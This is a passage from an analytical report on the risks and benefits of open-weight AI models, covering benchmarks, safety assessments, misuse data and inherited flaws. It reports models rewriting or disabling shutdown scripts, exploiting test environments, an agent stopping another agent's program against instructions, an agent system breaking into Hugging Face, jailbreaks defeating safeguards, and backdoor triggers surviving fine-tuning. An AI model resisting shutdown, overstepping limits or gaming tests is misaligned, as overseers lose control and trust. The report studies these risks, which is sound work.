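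*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) tested stronger open models on 25 newer biomedical studies, which first appeared between July and September 2026, after the training data of all eight models tested ended. A model received a study's research question and had to find public data, analyse it and report an estimate. It passed if the estimate fell within the study's 95% confidence interval or, for some findings, if it got the direction and statistical significance right. In a second condition, the model had no data or tools and had to guess from what it already knew.

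| Model | Weights | Passed without data, % | Passed with data, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 50.7 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 40.0 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 46.7 | 93.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 24.0 | 74.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 26.7 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 25.3 | 76.0 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Open | 26.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open | 24.0 | 56.0 |

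With data, closed models passed 89% of the tasks on average and open models passed 70%. Having data raised the average pass rate by similar amounts, 49 points for closed models and 44 for open ones, so much of the gap was already present without data. The open models' training data ended between September 2025 and January 2026, and the closed models' between March and June 2026. The new studies were therefore further from what the open models had learned, so the comparison is slightly unequal.

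GPT-6 Luna, a closed model, showed about as little prior knowledge as the open models when given no data, and it did worse than two of them when given data. If closed models were especially good at handling new problems, Luna should have done better than the open models with data. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 25 tasks and only one closed model with so little prior knowledge.

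### When the order depends on the rules

In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) tested 19 open and seven closed models on 50 cyber defence tasks and found no gap between the best open and closed models. The tasks come from CTI-REALM, a public benchmark in which a model reads a report about an attack, searches a company's activity logs for traces of it, and writes a rule to detect it.

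The original benchmark stops a model after 70 messages and gives it zero for the whole task, even if it completed some stages. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks. When Garg and colleagues removed this limit, its average score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. The original scores therefore partly measured whether a model finished quickly.

At 70 messages, the open Kimi K3 led with 0.69, 0.01 ahead of the best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and well within the margin of error. At 300 messages, the open GLM-5.3-flash led with 0.74 and cost $2 for all 50 tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 and cost $50. Another full run of GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70, which would have put it third, so Garg and colleagues claim parity among the leading models rather than a ranking.

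The models' ranking also depended on the measure used. A closed model, Grok 4.6, wrote the best detection queries, though two open models beat it overall. In the log-search stage, the benchmark gives credit when at least two different queries return results. The closed GPT-5.6 Terra did this in 52% of tasks and the open Nemotron 3 Ultra in 78%. When Garg and colleagues instead checked whether a model had tested its final query before submitting it, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 100% and Nemotron 3 Ultra 48%.

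These results weaken any general claim that open models fail at long tasks in specialised fields, but they don't show that open models had caught up with the best closed models. The seven closed models did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Open models could match slightly older closed models and still be several months behind the newest ones. The tasks and answers had also been public since March, so newer models of either kind may have been trained on them.

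Limits on effort also affect other cyber measurements. The Decoder describes a spring 2026 study by Lyptus Research that put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones. The study measured ability by how long a model's tasks would take a human to complete. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers allowed ten million tokens instead of two million. A lag measured at one token budget may not hold at another, especially if open models are cheap enough for users to give them more tokens.

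### Openness or resources

The private benchmarks and CAISI's tests are fairly good evidence that leading open models do worse on unfamiliar tests than their published scores suggest, but much weaker evidence that openness is the cause. Publishing a model's weights does not change them, so any effect of openness has to come from how developers train the models they publish or from which models they choose to publish.

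To compare costs, CAISI looked for an American closed model that was not significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks and did not cost much more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. It scored 41% on the private PortBench and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, so a closed model with similar public scores did about as badly on private questions. This is only one pair of models, but the result fits those for GPT-6 Luna, and both suggest that weakness on unfamiliar tasks comes with being a smaller or cheaper model.

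Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, more speculatively, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to China since 2022 and 72% to the United States.

Keeping a model closed does not make up for having fewer resources. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers can reach only through an interface, scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index in spring 2026, slightly below Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6. The lag also partly reflects what companies choose to release openly. OpenAI had ample resources when it released the open gpt-oss-120b and the closed GPT-5 two days apart, but it had trained the open model with roughly a thirteenth of the compute. The open model scored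 140.8, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5.

Openness could still contribute to the gap indirectly, because developers of open models have fewer logs of real use to learn from when they train the next one. Z.ai and DeepSeek also sell access to their models, so they have some logs, but nobody has measured how much having fewer affects their models' performance. Evaluators could get closer to an answer by deliberately repeating CAISI's accidental comparison, running the same private tests on dozens of open and closed models with similar public scores and known training compute.

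## Safety tests of individual open models

A capability lag describes open models as a group, so it does not show whether a particular model is safe to release. That requires testing the model itself, both for dangerous skills and for how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI, Concordia AI, two government institutes and Epoch AI have each tested a different open-weight model in this way. Only OpenAI retrained its model before testing it.

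### Training gpt-oss for the worst case

A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish will probably underestimate the risk, because anyone can fine-tune the weights afterwards. OpenAI therefore did this fine-tuning itself before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff carried it out with full access to the weights and the company's training software.

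The researchers trained the model to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in two fields. In biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. In cybersecurity, they had it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a hacker looks for hidden text on a deliberately insecure system.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High" capability in both fields, so gpt-oss should be below that level too. OpenAI's safety policy requires much stronger safeguards for models that reach "High". Compared with other open models of the time, the fine-tuned gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision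 to release the model.

The comparisons with o3 and with other open models are stronger together than either would be alone because they use different baselines. The o3 comparison uses the pre-AI baseline in OpenAI's policy, which defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. The comparison with other open models uses a post-AI baseline, and a developer that relied on it alone would face the objection that small increases in capability add up over successive releases. The o3 comparison depends on OpenAI having assessed o3 correctly, and OpenAI made that assessment itself.

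The main weakness is that people who download the model later may have better methods. If *M*(*a*(*θ*)) is again the model's score on a dangerous skill after modification *a*, then

highest *M* among the modifications OpenAI tried ≤ highest *M* among all the modifications people can make.

The left side is OpenAI's estimate of the worst case. The right side is the actual worst case, which can rise as people invent new training methods or collect better data, for as long as copies of the weights exist. They may not need to change the weights, because a larger token budget can also raise a model's scores, as in the Lyptus Research study.

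How long a good test result holds depends on how far the model scored below the intolerable level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this level is 60, the fine-tuned model scores 50, and better methods add 4 points a year. The model would reach 60 after two and a half years, and by then nobody could withdraw its released weights.

OpenAI's staff were probably better at fine-tuning than almost any attacker in 2025, so the estimate may have been close to the truth at the time. An attacker in late 2026 has little reason to start from gpt-oss when much stronger open models are available. As the model becomes obsolete, errors in the estimate matter less on a post-AI baseline but just as much on a pre-AI baseline. Repeating the experiment on gpt-oss with today's methods would be a cheap way to learn how quickly such estimates go out of date.

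The study is also limited to two fields. It provides no evidence about fraud, for example, where a much weaker model may be enough.

### An outside assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned an outside organisation, Concordia AI, to test the version of V4 Pro it released on 13 August. The results are in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek played no part in designing, running or interpreting the tests and did not review, revise or veto the findings.

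These terms remove the most direct ways for a sponsor to influence a report. Some indirect pressure may remain, since an organisation that does consulting has a reason to keep its clients happy. Concordia AI has also worked with Z.AI, the developer of one of the models in the comparison. But the published findings are unflattering enough to suggest that the terms worked.

The testers had only black-box access, so they sent prompts through an interface and read the replies. They did not fine-tune the model. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the 84-page report contains 36 evaluations: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack. Concordia AI compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

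| Risk area | What Concordia AI found |
|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on selected tests and may lower knowledge barriers for some tasks |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but less than the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Covert attempts are easier to spot than the April version's. Avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often than that version, but clearly less than other models |
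| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open models. This is unsurprising, since in April CAISI had placed its predecessor about eight months behind the frontier. The model beat people on selected biology tests, but Le Monde Informatique notes that the results do not establish that it could help at every stage of developing a weapon.

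The safeguards were the greater concern. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when the testers used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and adapted them to its replies. Adding service-side safeguards improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model was at least as safe as comparable open models with these safeguards, but broke safety rules much more often without them.

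DeepSeek's customers and people who download the weights therefore face different risks from the same model. Concordia AI concludes that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pose less risk in use. *DeepSeek pays for outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas, so this finding does not depend on one team's choice of prompts.

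Even the results without service-side safeguards are probably too favourable for downloaded copies, which users can modify. Those results are for the weights as DeepSeek published them, and nothing in Concordia AI's tests suggests that V4 Pro would withstand modification better than the smaller models in TamperBench did.

### Rewriting the shutdown script

Press coverage focused on one result from the loss-of-control tests. The model worked on a task in an environment containing a script that would switch it off. It rewrote the script to keep running in 40% of the relevant cases without service-side safeguards and in 12% with them.

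Concordia AI advises caution, because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, puts the share at 80% of the runs without safeguards. If that figure is right and covers the same runs, a little arithmetic shows how far it limits the result. Let *r* be the rate of rewriting in runs where the model showed signs of recognising the test, and *u* the rate in the others. Then

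0.8 × *r* + 0.2 × *u* = 0.4.

The equation allows any value from 0% to 100% for *u*, the rate that matters most for ordinary use. Across that range, *r* must lie between 25% and 50%, so the model rewrote the script in at least a quarter of the runs in which it seemed to recognise a test.

The direction of the error is also unclear. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would rewrite the script more often in real use, while one that treats the scenario as a puzzle and the script as an obstacle might do so less often. Concordia AI did see some tendency to bypass the intended way of solving a problem by searching for answers or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment. Faisal says the researchers warn against reading the behaviour as evidence of intent.

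A similar test of a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, shows how much the wording of the instructions can matter. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested the model through its public interface and took no money from DeepSeek. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, it disabled the software in 2%.

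One sentence of instruction cut the rate about twentyfold, while DeepSeek's service-side safeguards cut it about threefold in Concordia AI's test, though the two drops are not strictly comparable because the models and tests differ. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can add such a sentence but does not get DeepSeek's service-side safeguards. Instructions do not always work, however. In a longer task, the Flash model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory despite instructions not to interfere with it. Fangcun AI, too, warned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

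The similar results give no sign that DeepSeek's money made Concordia AI's assessment more lenient. The percentages don't estimate how often a model would resist being switched off in actual use, where operators give different instructions and may not let the model edit the off switch.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July. Both are government institutes, so the testers did not depend on Moonshot AI for payment. They tested only cyber capabilities. They ran some of their usual tests but not all, because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model.

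ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. It measures how far the model gets towards a complete attack on each flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open model in this field. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

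Zero successes out of 41 is clearly different from 20, but it doesn't show that the model can never succeed. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of similar ones, a model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail on all of them about one time in twenty (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05). A 7% success rate could be enough for an attacker with hundreds of flaws to try.

The institutes also ran the simulated company-network attack that AISI had used to estimate the cyber lag. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

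Whether the average or the single success matters more depends on the question. The average is the better guide to how Kimi K3 compares with other models, and by that measure it was well behind. For an attacker, one success may be enough. At a true rate of 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

One success in ten gives a very rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%. Repeated attempts would also be harder against a real company, which might notice the first one. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that a route through it existed. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended networks where someone directs the model to attack and gives it a way in.

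The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry them out. To measure the full ability of the American closed models, the institutes tested them with the service-side safeguards switched off, but the public can only use them with the safeguards on. A criminal who cannot get round those safeguards may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger closed model. The gap in scores measures the difference in capability, while marginal risk depends on the help that people can actually get from each model.

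Anthropic tested this difference on GLM-5.3, a later open model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique or setting, and that the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledge that defenders can also use the model.

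Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its findings need support from people with less at stake. Its findings on capability have some outside support. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. The most relevant outside evidence on safeguards comes from Epoch AI, which was investigating a different question.

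### Firefox fixes and the time defenders have

When programmers fix a security flaw in an open-source browser, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update. During this delay, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the correction to work out what the flaw was. This used to take considerable time and expertise, which kept the number of attackers small.

Epoch AI funded and ran an experiment to test whether GLM-5.3 could use public security fixes to write working exploits. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. The researchers worked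 offline and reached the model through hosted interfaces. They presented the task as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any hosting company, including Z.ai, refused or intervened.

The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack after the preparation is finished. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. Part of that went to building a realistic test environment. An attacker would not need all of the research, but a beginner with $1,000 would not have had Epoch AI's preparation to start from. For a criminal group, the preparation cost per version falls as it attacks more versions.

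The period of danger before an update arrives is roughly

time from published fix to update − time needed to build an attack.

If a fix becomes public seven days before the update, an attack that takes two days to build leaves users exposed for five days, and one that takes 12 hours leaves them exposed for six and a half. If programmers kept the fix private until two days before the update, the slower attack would not be ready before the update, and the faster one would leave users exposed for a day and a half. People who put off installing updates remain exposed for longer in every case.

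Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates weekly, but even that may be too slow.

Similar attempts on Chrome failed, at a cost of about $100,000. Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a more capable open model might succeed. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a separate flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October, and this should make similar attacks more difficult. The researchers do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

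### What a pass or a fail means

The four studies test different parts of what happens to an open model after release.

| | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | OpenAI | DeepSeek | British and US governments | Epoch AI |
| Who tested | OpenAI | Concordia AI | UK AISI and CAISI | Epoch AI |
| Access | Weights and training software | Interface | Hosted model | Hosted interfaces |
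| Compared use with and without service-side safeguards | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fine-tuned for dangerous skills | Yes | No | No | No |
| Target of cyber tests | Practice challenges | Mostly benchmarks | Known flaws and a simulated network | Browser versions then in use, offline |

A test of dangerous capability is most informative when the model succeeds. Epoch AI's six attacks prove that GLM-5.3 could do the work under those conditions, and later tests cannot change that, although a change in Firefox can make the ability less useful. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the methods and effort the testers used. Concordia AI's statement that V4 Pro cannot complete an attack on a live target should be qualified in the same way. The result is good evidence of what an ordinary user of the published model could do in November 2026, but weaker evidence of what a skilled group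 could do after fine-tuning it.

Among the reassuring results, OpenAI's for gpt-oss is the most informative because the testers tried hardest to make the model dangerous. It is also the oldest, and it comes from the company that wanted to release the model. The same scores would have been more credible from a government institute with the same access.

One successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail. If a model resisted every jailbreak tested, that would reassure customers of a hosted version but reveal little about a downloaded one, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. It is therefore safer to assume that determined attackers will get past an open-weight model's safeguards, and to base the release decision on its capabilities. Built-in safeguards still matter for the much larger number of people who use a model without modifying it.

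A rate such as 40% in the shutdown test can be used to compare two versions of a model in the same scenario, or a model's use with and without safeguards, if the model detects the test about equally often in both conditions. The rate does not prove that the model is dangerous or set an upper limit on the danger.

None of the three assessments from 2026 included fine-tuning for dangerous skills, although the models they tested are more capable than gpt-oss. UK AISI and CAISI could not have done it in July without help from Moonshot AI, because the weights were not yet public. Any group with enough computing power can now repeat OpenAI's experiment on a current open model, but a worrying result would come too late to prevent the release. To get the result before release, the developer would have to run the experiment itself or give outside testers early access to the weights.

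## Observations of use and misuse after release

Safety tests measure what researchers can get a model to do when they try hard. It is harder to learn how other people use open-weight models, because developers don't see most of that use. Researchers have to infer it from download counts, the contents of model-sharing sites, reports of harm and users' own descriptions.

### Downloads, derived models and actual use

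*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American companies for 15.8%. Individuals and community groups, many of whom adapt or compress other people's models, had also gained ground on the large American companies.

These download figures are a poor measure of how many people use a model. A software company that tests its product 100 times a day, downloading a fresh copy of the model each time, would add 3,000 downloads a month, even if nobody uses the model for anything else. A hospital that downloads the same model once and serves 500 doctors from it would add only one. Download counts also leave out people who use a model through a hosting company. The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b could therefore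 correspond to far fewer than 3 million users, or to more.

Counts of derived models have a similar problem. The 170,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen family include compressed copies and abandoned experiments as well as products with many customers.

Traffic is a better measure where someone can see it. OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to many models, studied 100 trillion tokens of its traffic with the investment firm a16z in *State of AI* (2025). Over about a year, Chinese open models handled an average of 13% of the weekly tokens, and open models from other countries handled a little under 14%. The Chinese share rose from about 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, so they are probably more willing than most people to try a new open one. Its records also exclude models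 that people run on their own machines, which they can do with open weights but not closed ones.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that open models are widely used and that Chinese developers' share grew quickly in 2025, but not to determine what most of that use is for.

### Sexual abuse imagery

The clearest evidence of harm concerns sexual images of real people and of children. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports almost 35,000 versions of open image models, each adapted to depict a particular person, on two public sites, Hugging Face and Civitai. Most were on Civitai. Together, the models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96% of the models depicted women. Many of the descriptions indicated that the models were intended for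 making intimate images without consent.

The 15 million downloads average roughly 430 per model. Like other download counts, they are a poor measure of how many people used the models, or how much, since one person may have downloaded hundreds of models or made thousands of images with one. The models themselves are firmer evidence because someone had to choose a person and train each model to reproduce that person's likeness, although not every such model is for sexual images.

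The main source on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts may legally view and assess such material. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and analysts placed 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw that year.

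The measured growth of AI-generated child sexual abuse material depends on what is counted. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a 14% increase in images and videos, while IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives a 154% increase in reports, each of which can contain many images. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives a count of 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

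| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | – |
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | – |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Still images | About 7,030 | 4,512 | 6,310 |

The two approximate figures follow from the 14% increase. If they are right, the number of still images fell by more than a third in 2025 while videos became common, then rose steeply in 2026. The 6,310 and 8,029 figures are not comparable because the newer one covers only still images, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes.

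Reports from children have also increased. In the first half of 2026, a British service for removing sexual images of children received 420 reports of pictures that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software.

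None of these counts separates images made with open models from the rest, and offenders can remove the file information that would identify the model. But IWF analysts, who read the forums where offenders exchange advice, describe open models as the "tool of choice". Casper and colleagues also conclude that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making this material.

Offenders mostly choose open-weight models for the same features that other users value. A model on someone's own computer has no moderator and keeps no record that a company could hand to the police. Image models became good while still small enough to run on a home computer, so offenders did not need a hosting company. Some forums advise against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, or ban people who try to use them for this purpose, because the company might trace the user.

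Adapting a model also came to require less computing power. People can train an add-on, called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), to change what a model produces without retraining the whole model. The files are small and work offline, so they are easy to share and very hard to remove from circulation. In December 2025, analysts examined one forum and found 202 adapted models, including some that reproduce the likeness of known abuse victims. These models draw on past abuse to produce new images of the victims, and deleting any one image does not prevent more from being made.

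Offenders also use closed services, some of which launched without adequate safeguards, according to IWF. A good deal of this material would probably exist even without open weights. But in the forum evidence, offenders themselves explain why a monitored service would not suit them. This makes the case for a large marginal risk much stronger here than in any other area, though nobody can quantify that risk.

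### Cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an increase across sectors as attackers delegate more of the work to machines.

The attackers use agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that let a language model run hacking tools, read the results and choose the next step. Security teams developed them to test their own defences. The best known, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. A framework needs a model to run, and in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access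 to closed models without the developers' permission.

The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run repeatedly. The agency says they give attackers no ability a typical attacker would lack, and that the attackers exploit no new kinds of weakness. At present the frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. Good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency has seen. Most of the additional harm therefore seems to come from the number of attempts, which matters most to organisations that have not fixed old weaknesses.

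How much of the rise is due to open weights? Let *a* be the share of AI-assisted attacks that use an open model, and *n* the share of those attacks that would not have happened if the weights had stayed private. Then

share of attacks due to open weights = *a* × *n*.

If 60% of the attacks used open models and two thirds of those attackers would otherwise have bought access from a reseller, the share of attacks due to open weights would be 0.6 × ⅓ = 20%. These numbers are invented because the agency published no split between open models and resold access. Even with that split, *n*, the fraction of open-model attackers who would not have switched (⅓ here), would be hard to estimate because it depends on how easily attackers can switch. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets already sell jailbroken models, custom models and complete hacking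 services, so many attackers probably could. If closed developers got better at shutting out resellers, *n* and the share due to open weights would both rise, even if the open models stayed the same.

An investigator who tried to measure *a* would probably get it wrong, because closed developers keep logs, while attackers who run their own models leave none with a developer. For example, if 50 attacks used open models and 50 used resold access to closed models, and investigators could identify the model in 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, they would record 5 and 30. Open models would then seem to account for 14% of the attacks instead of half.

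Misuse of open models is also missing from closed developers' reports. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising a year of Anthropic's misuse reports, points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

The timing of the rise in attacks doesn't show which tools caused it, because the frameworks, the open models and the resellers were all available by then. The agency blames the combination. In an earlier assessment, NCSC expected most groups to use both commercial and open-source models, and thought open releases would probably make it easier to build specialised tools for attack and defence.

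Records also lag behind events. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that on 3 November officials were warning of an unprecedented rise in the coming months, although experts had not yet observed more exploitation to match the many newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had begun to rise in September. The two statements may refer to different things, but victims often take weeks to discover an intrusion and work out how it happened, so a low number of recorded attacks in a month is weak evidence that few occurred.

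We can reasonably conclude that criminals use open models in real attacks, which the laboratory cyber tests had already made likely. The size of the effect remains unknown, and some of the rise may be due to resold access rather than open weights.

### Benefits, by the same standard

A benefit should pass the same tests as the harms above. Someone should have observed it, and it should be one that would not have happened as easily, or at all, with closed models alone.

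Research meets this standard best. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a nearly leading model. Several of the experiments on fine-tuning also required weights. Nadaf's work on emergent misalignment depended on changing a model's internal calculations throughout training, which no ordinary interface allows. Developers of closed models could have done such work themselves or invited outsiders to do it, so some of the findings would probably have appeared anyway. But fewer people would have chosen the questions or been able to check the answers.

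The practical effect of this research on safety is less clear. Papers, like deepfake models on public sites, are observable outputs, but the number of papers does not measure how many accidents the research prevented.

The best-documented practical benefit was in Hugging Face's response to an attack in July 2026. An autonomous system of AI agents that OpenAI had been running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

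To reconstruct what had happened, its security team had to feed large numbers of real attack commands into a language model. The team first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", as Fortune (2026) quotes the company. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The Stack quotes the company as saying that this also kept the attackers' data on its own infrastructure.

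Some headlines went further and described the Chinese model as fending off the attack. Its stated use was forensic analysis, which helps a company find out what the intruders reached and close the routes they used, but happens after at least part of the break-in. Hugging Face also has an interest in the story because its business is hosting open models. Still, the account is specific. The team needed a capability, could not get it from closed providers when it mattered, and got it from an open model.

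Closed providers could remove part of this advantage by approving security teams in advance. An approved team would still have to send its logs to another company, and a small organisation might not have applied before it was attacked. It is also unknown how much longer the analysis would have taken without GLM-5.2. Attackers also want a model that can handle attack code without refusing, which is what helped the defenders here.

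Private hosting is hard to document, whether the use is legitimate or harmful. A clinic that analyses patient records on its own computer does not appear in usage statistics unless it chooses to publish. Anyone who assumes a large hidden volume of crime should also allow for a large hidden volume of ordinary work, though neither assumption establishes how much good or harm the hidden use does.

Lower cost looks easier to measure. In the cyber defence tests by Garg and colleagues, an open model did about as well as closed ones for a small fraction of the cost. But a price list gives the saving only for someone who would have bought the closed model and can use the cheaper one just as well. A user who hosts the model privately also has to pay for hardware whether it is busy or not. If a suitable machine costs $4,000 a month and a hosting company charges $2 per million tokens, private hosting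 becomes cheaper only above

4,000 / 2 = 2,000 million tokens a month.

These prices are invented, but they illustrate why many small users will rent an open model and give up some of the privacy, and why a large user may get both benefits. Criminals get the same low prices, which helps them use attack frameworks that rely on many attempts.

### Flaws that pass from one model to many

A flaw in a popular open model could reappear in thousands of products. Whether it does depends on how people made the derived model. A compressed copy computes almost the same function as the original and will share most of its faults. With a LoRA, the original weights stay frozen and the add-on supplies a correction. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

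*W*′ = *W* + *B* · *A*

where *B* and *A* are two much narrower tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas *B* and *A* with a width of 16 hold 131,072 between them, or 0.8% as many. All of the original is still there, and the add-on changes only what its training gave it a reason to change.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but nothing in the process pushes it to correct a fault that never appears in the new training data. In the two-input example of feature distortion, fine-tuning left the weight *b*₂ at its original value, which happened to be right. If pretraining had set it to the wrong value of 0.4, it would have stayed there, and the developer's tests on data similar to the training data would have missed the error.

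Flaws planted deliberately in a model can survive fine-tuning. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted hidden triggers in language models, then fine-tuned them to detect spam, toxic comments or the sentiment of a review. An attacker could still control the fine-tuned model's output by inserting a chosen word into the text. These were small classifiers, and the attack is harder when the attacker knows nothing about the later task. Casper and colleagues list such backdoors among the risks of long supply chains, in which successive developers, often in different countries, modify a model and it becomes hard to tell who is responsible for a fault.

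Cao and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Developers who build on a base model may therefore lose some of its safeguards while still inheriting its hidden faults.

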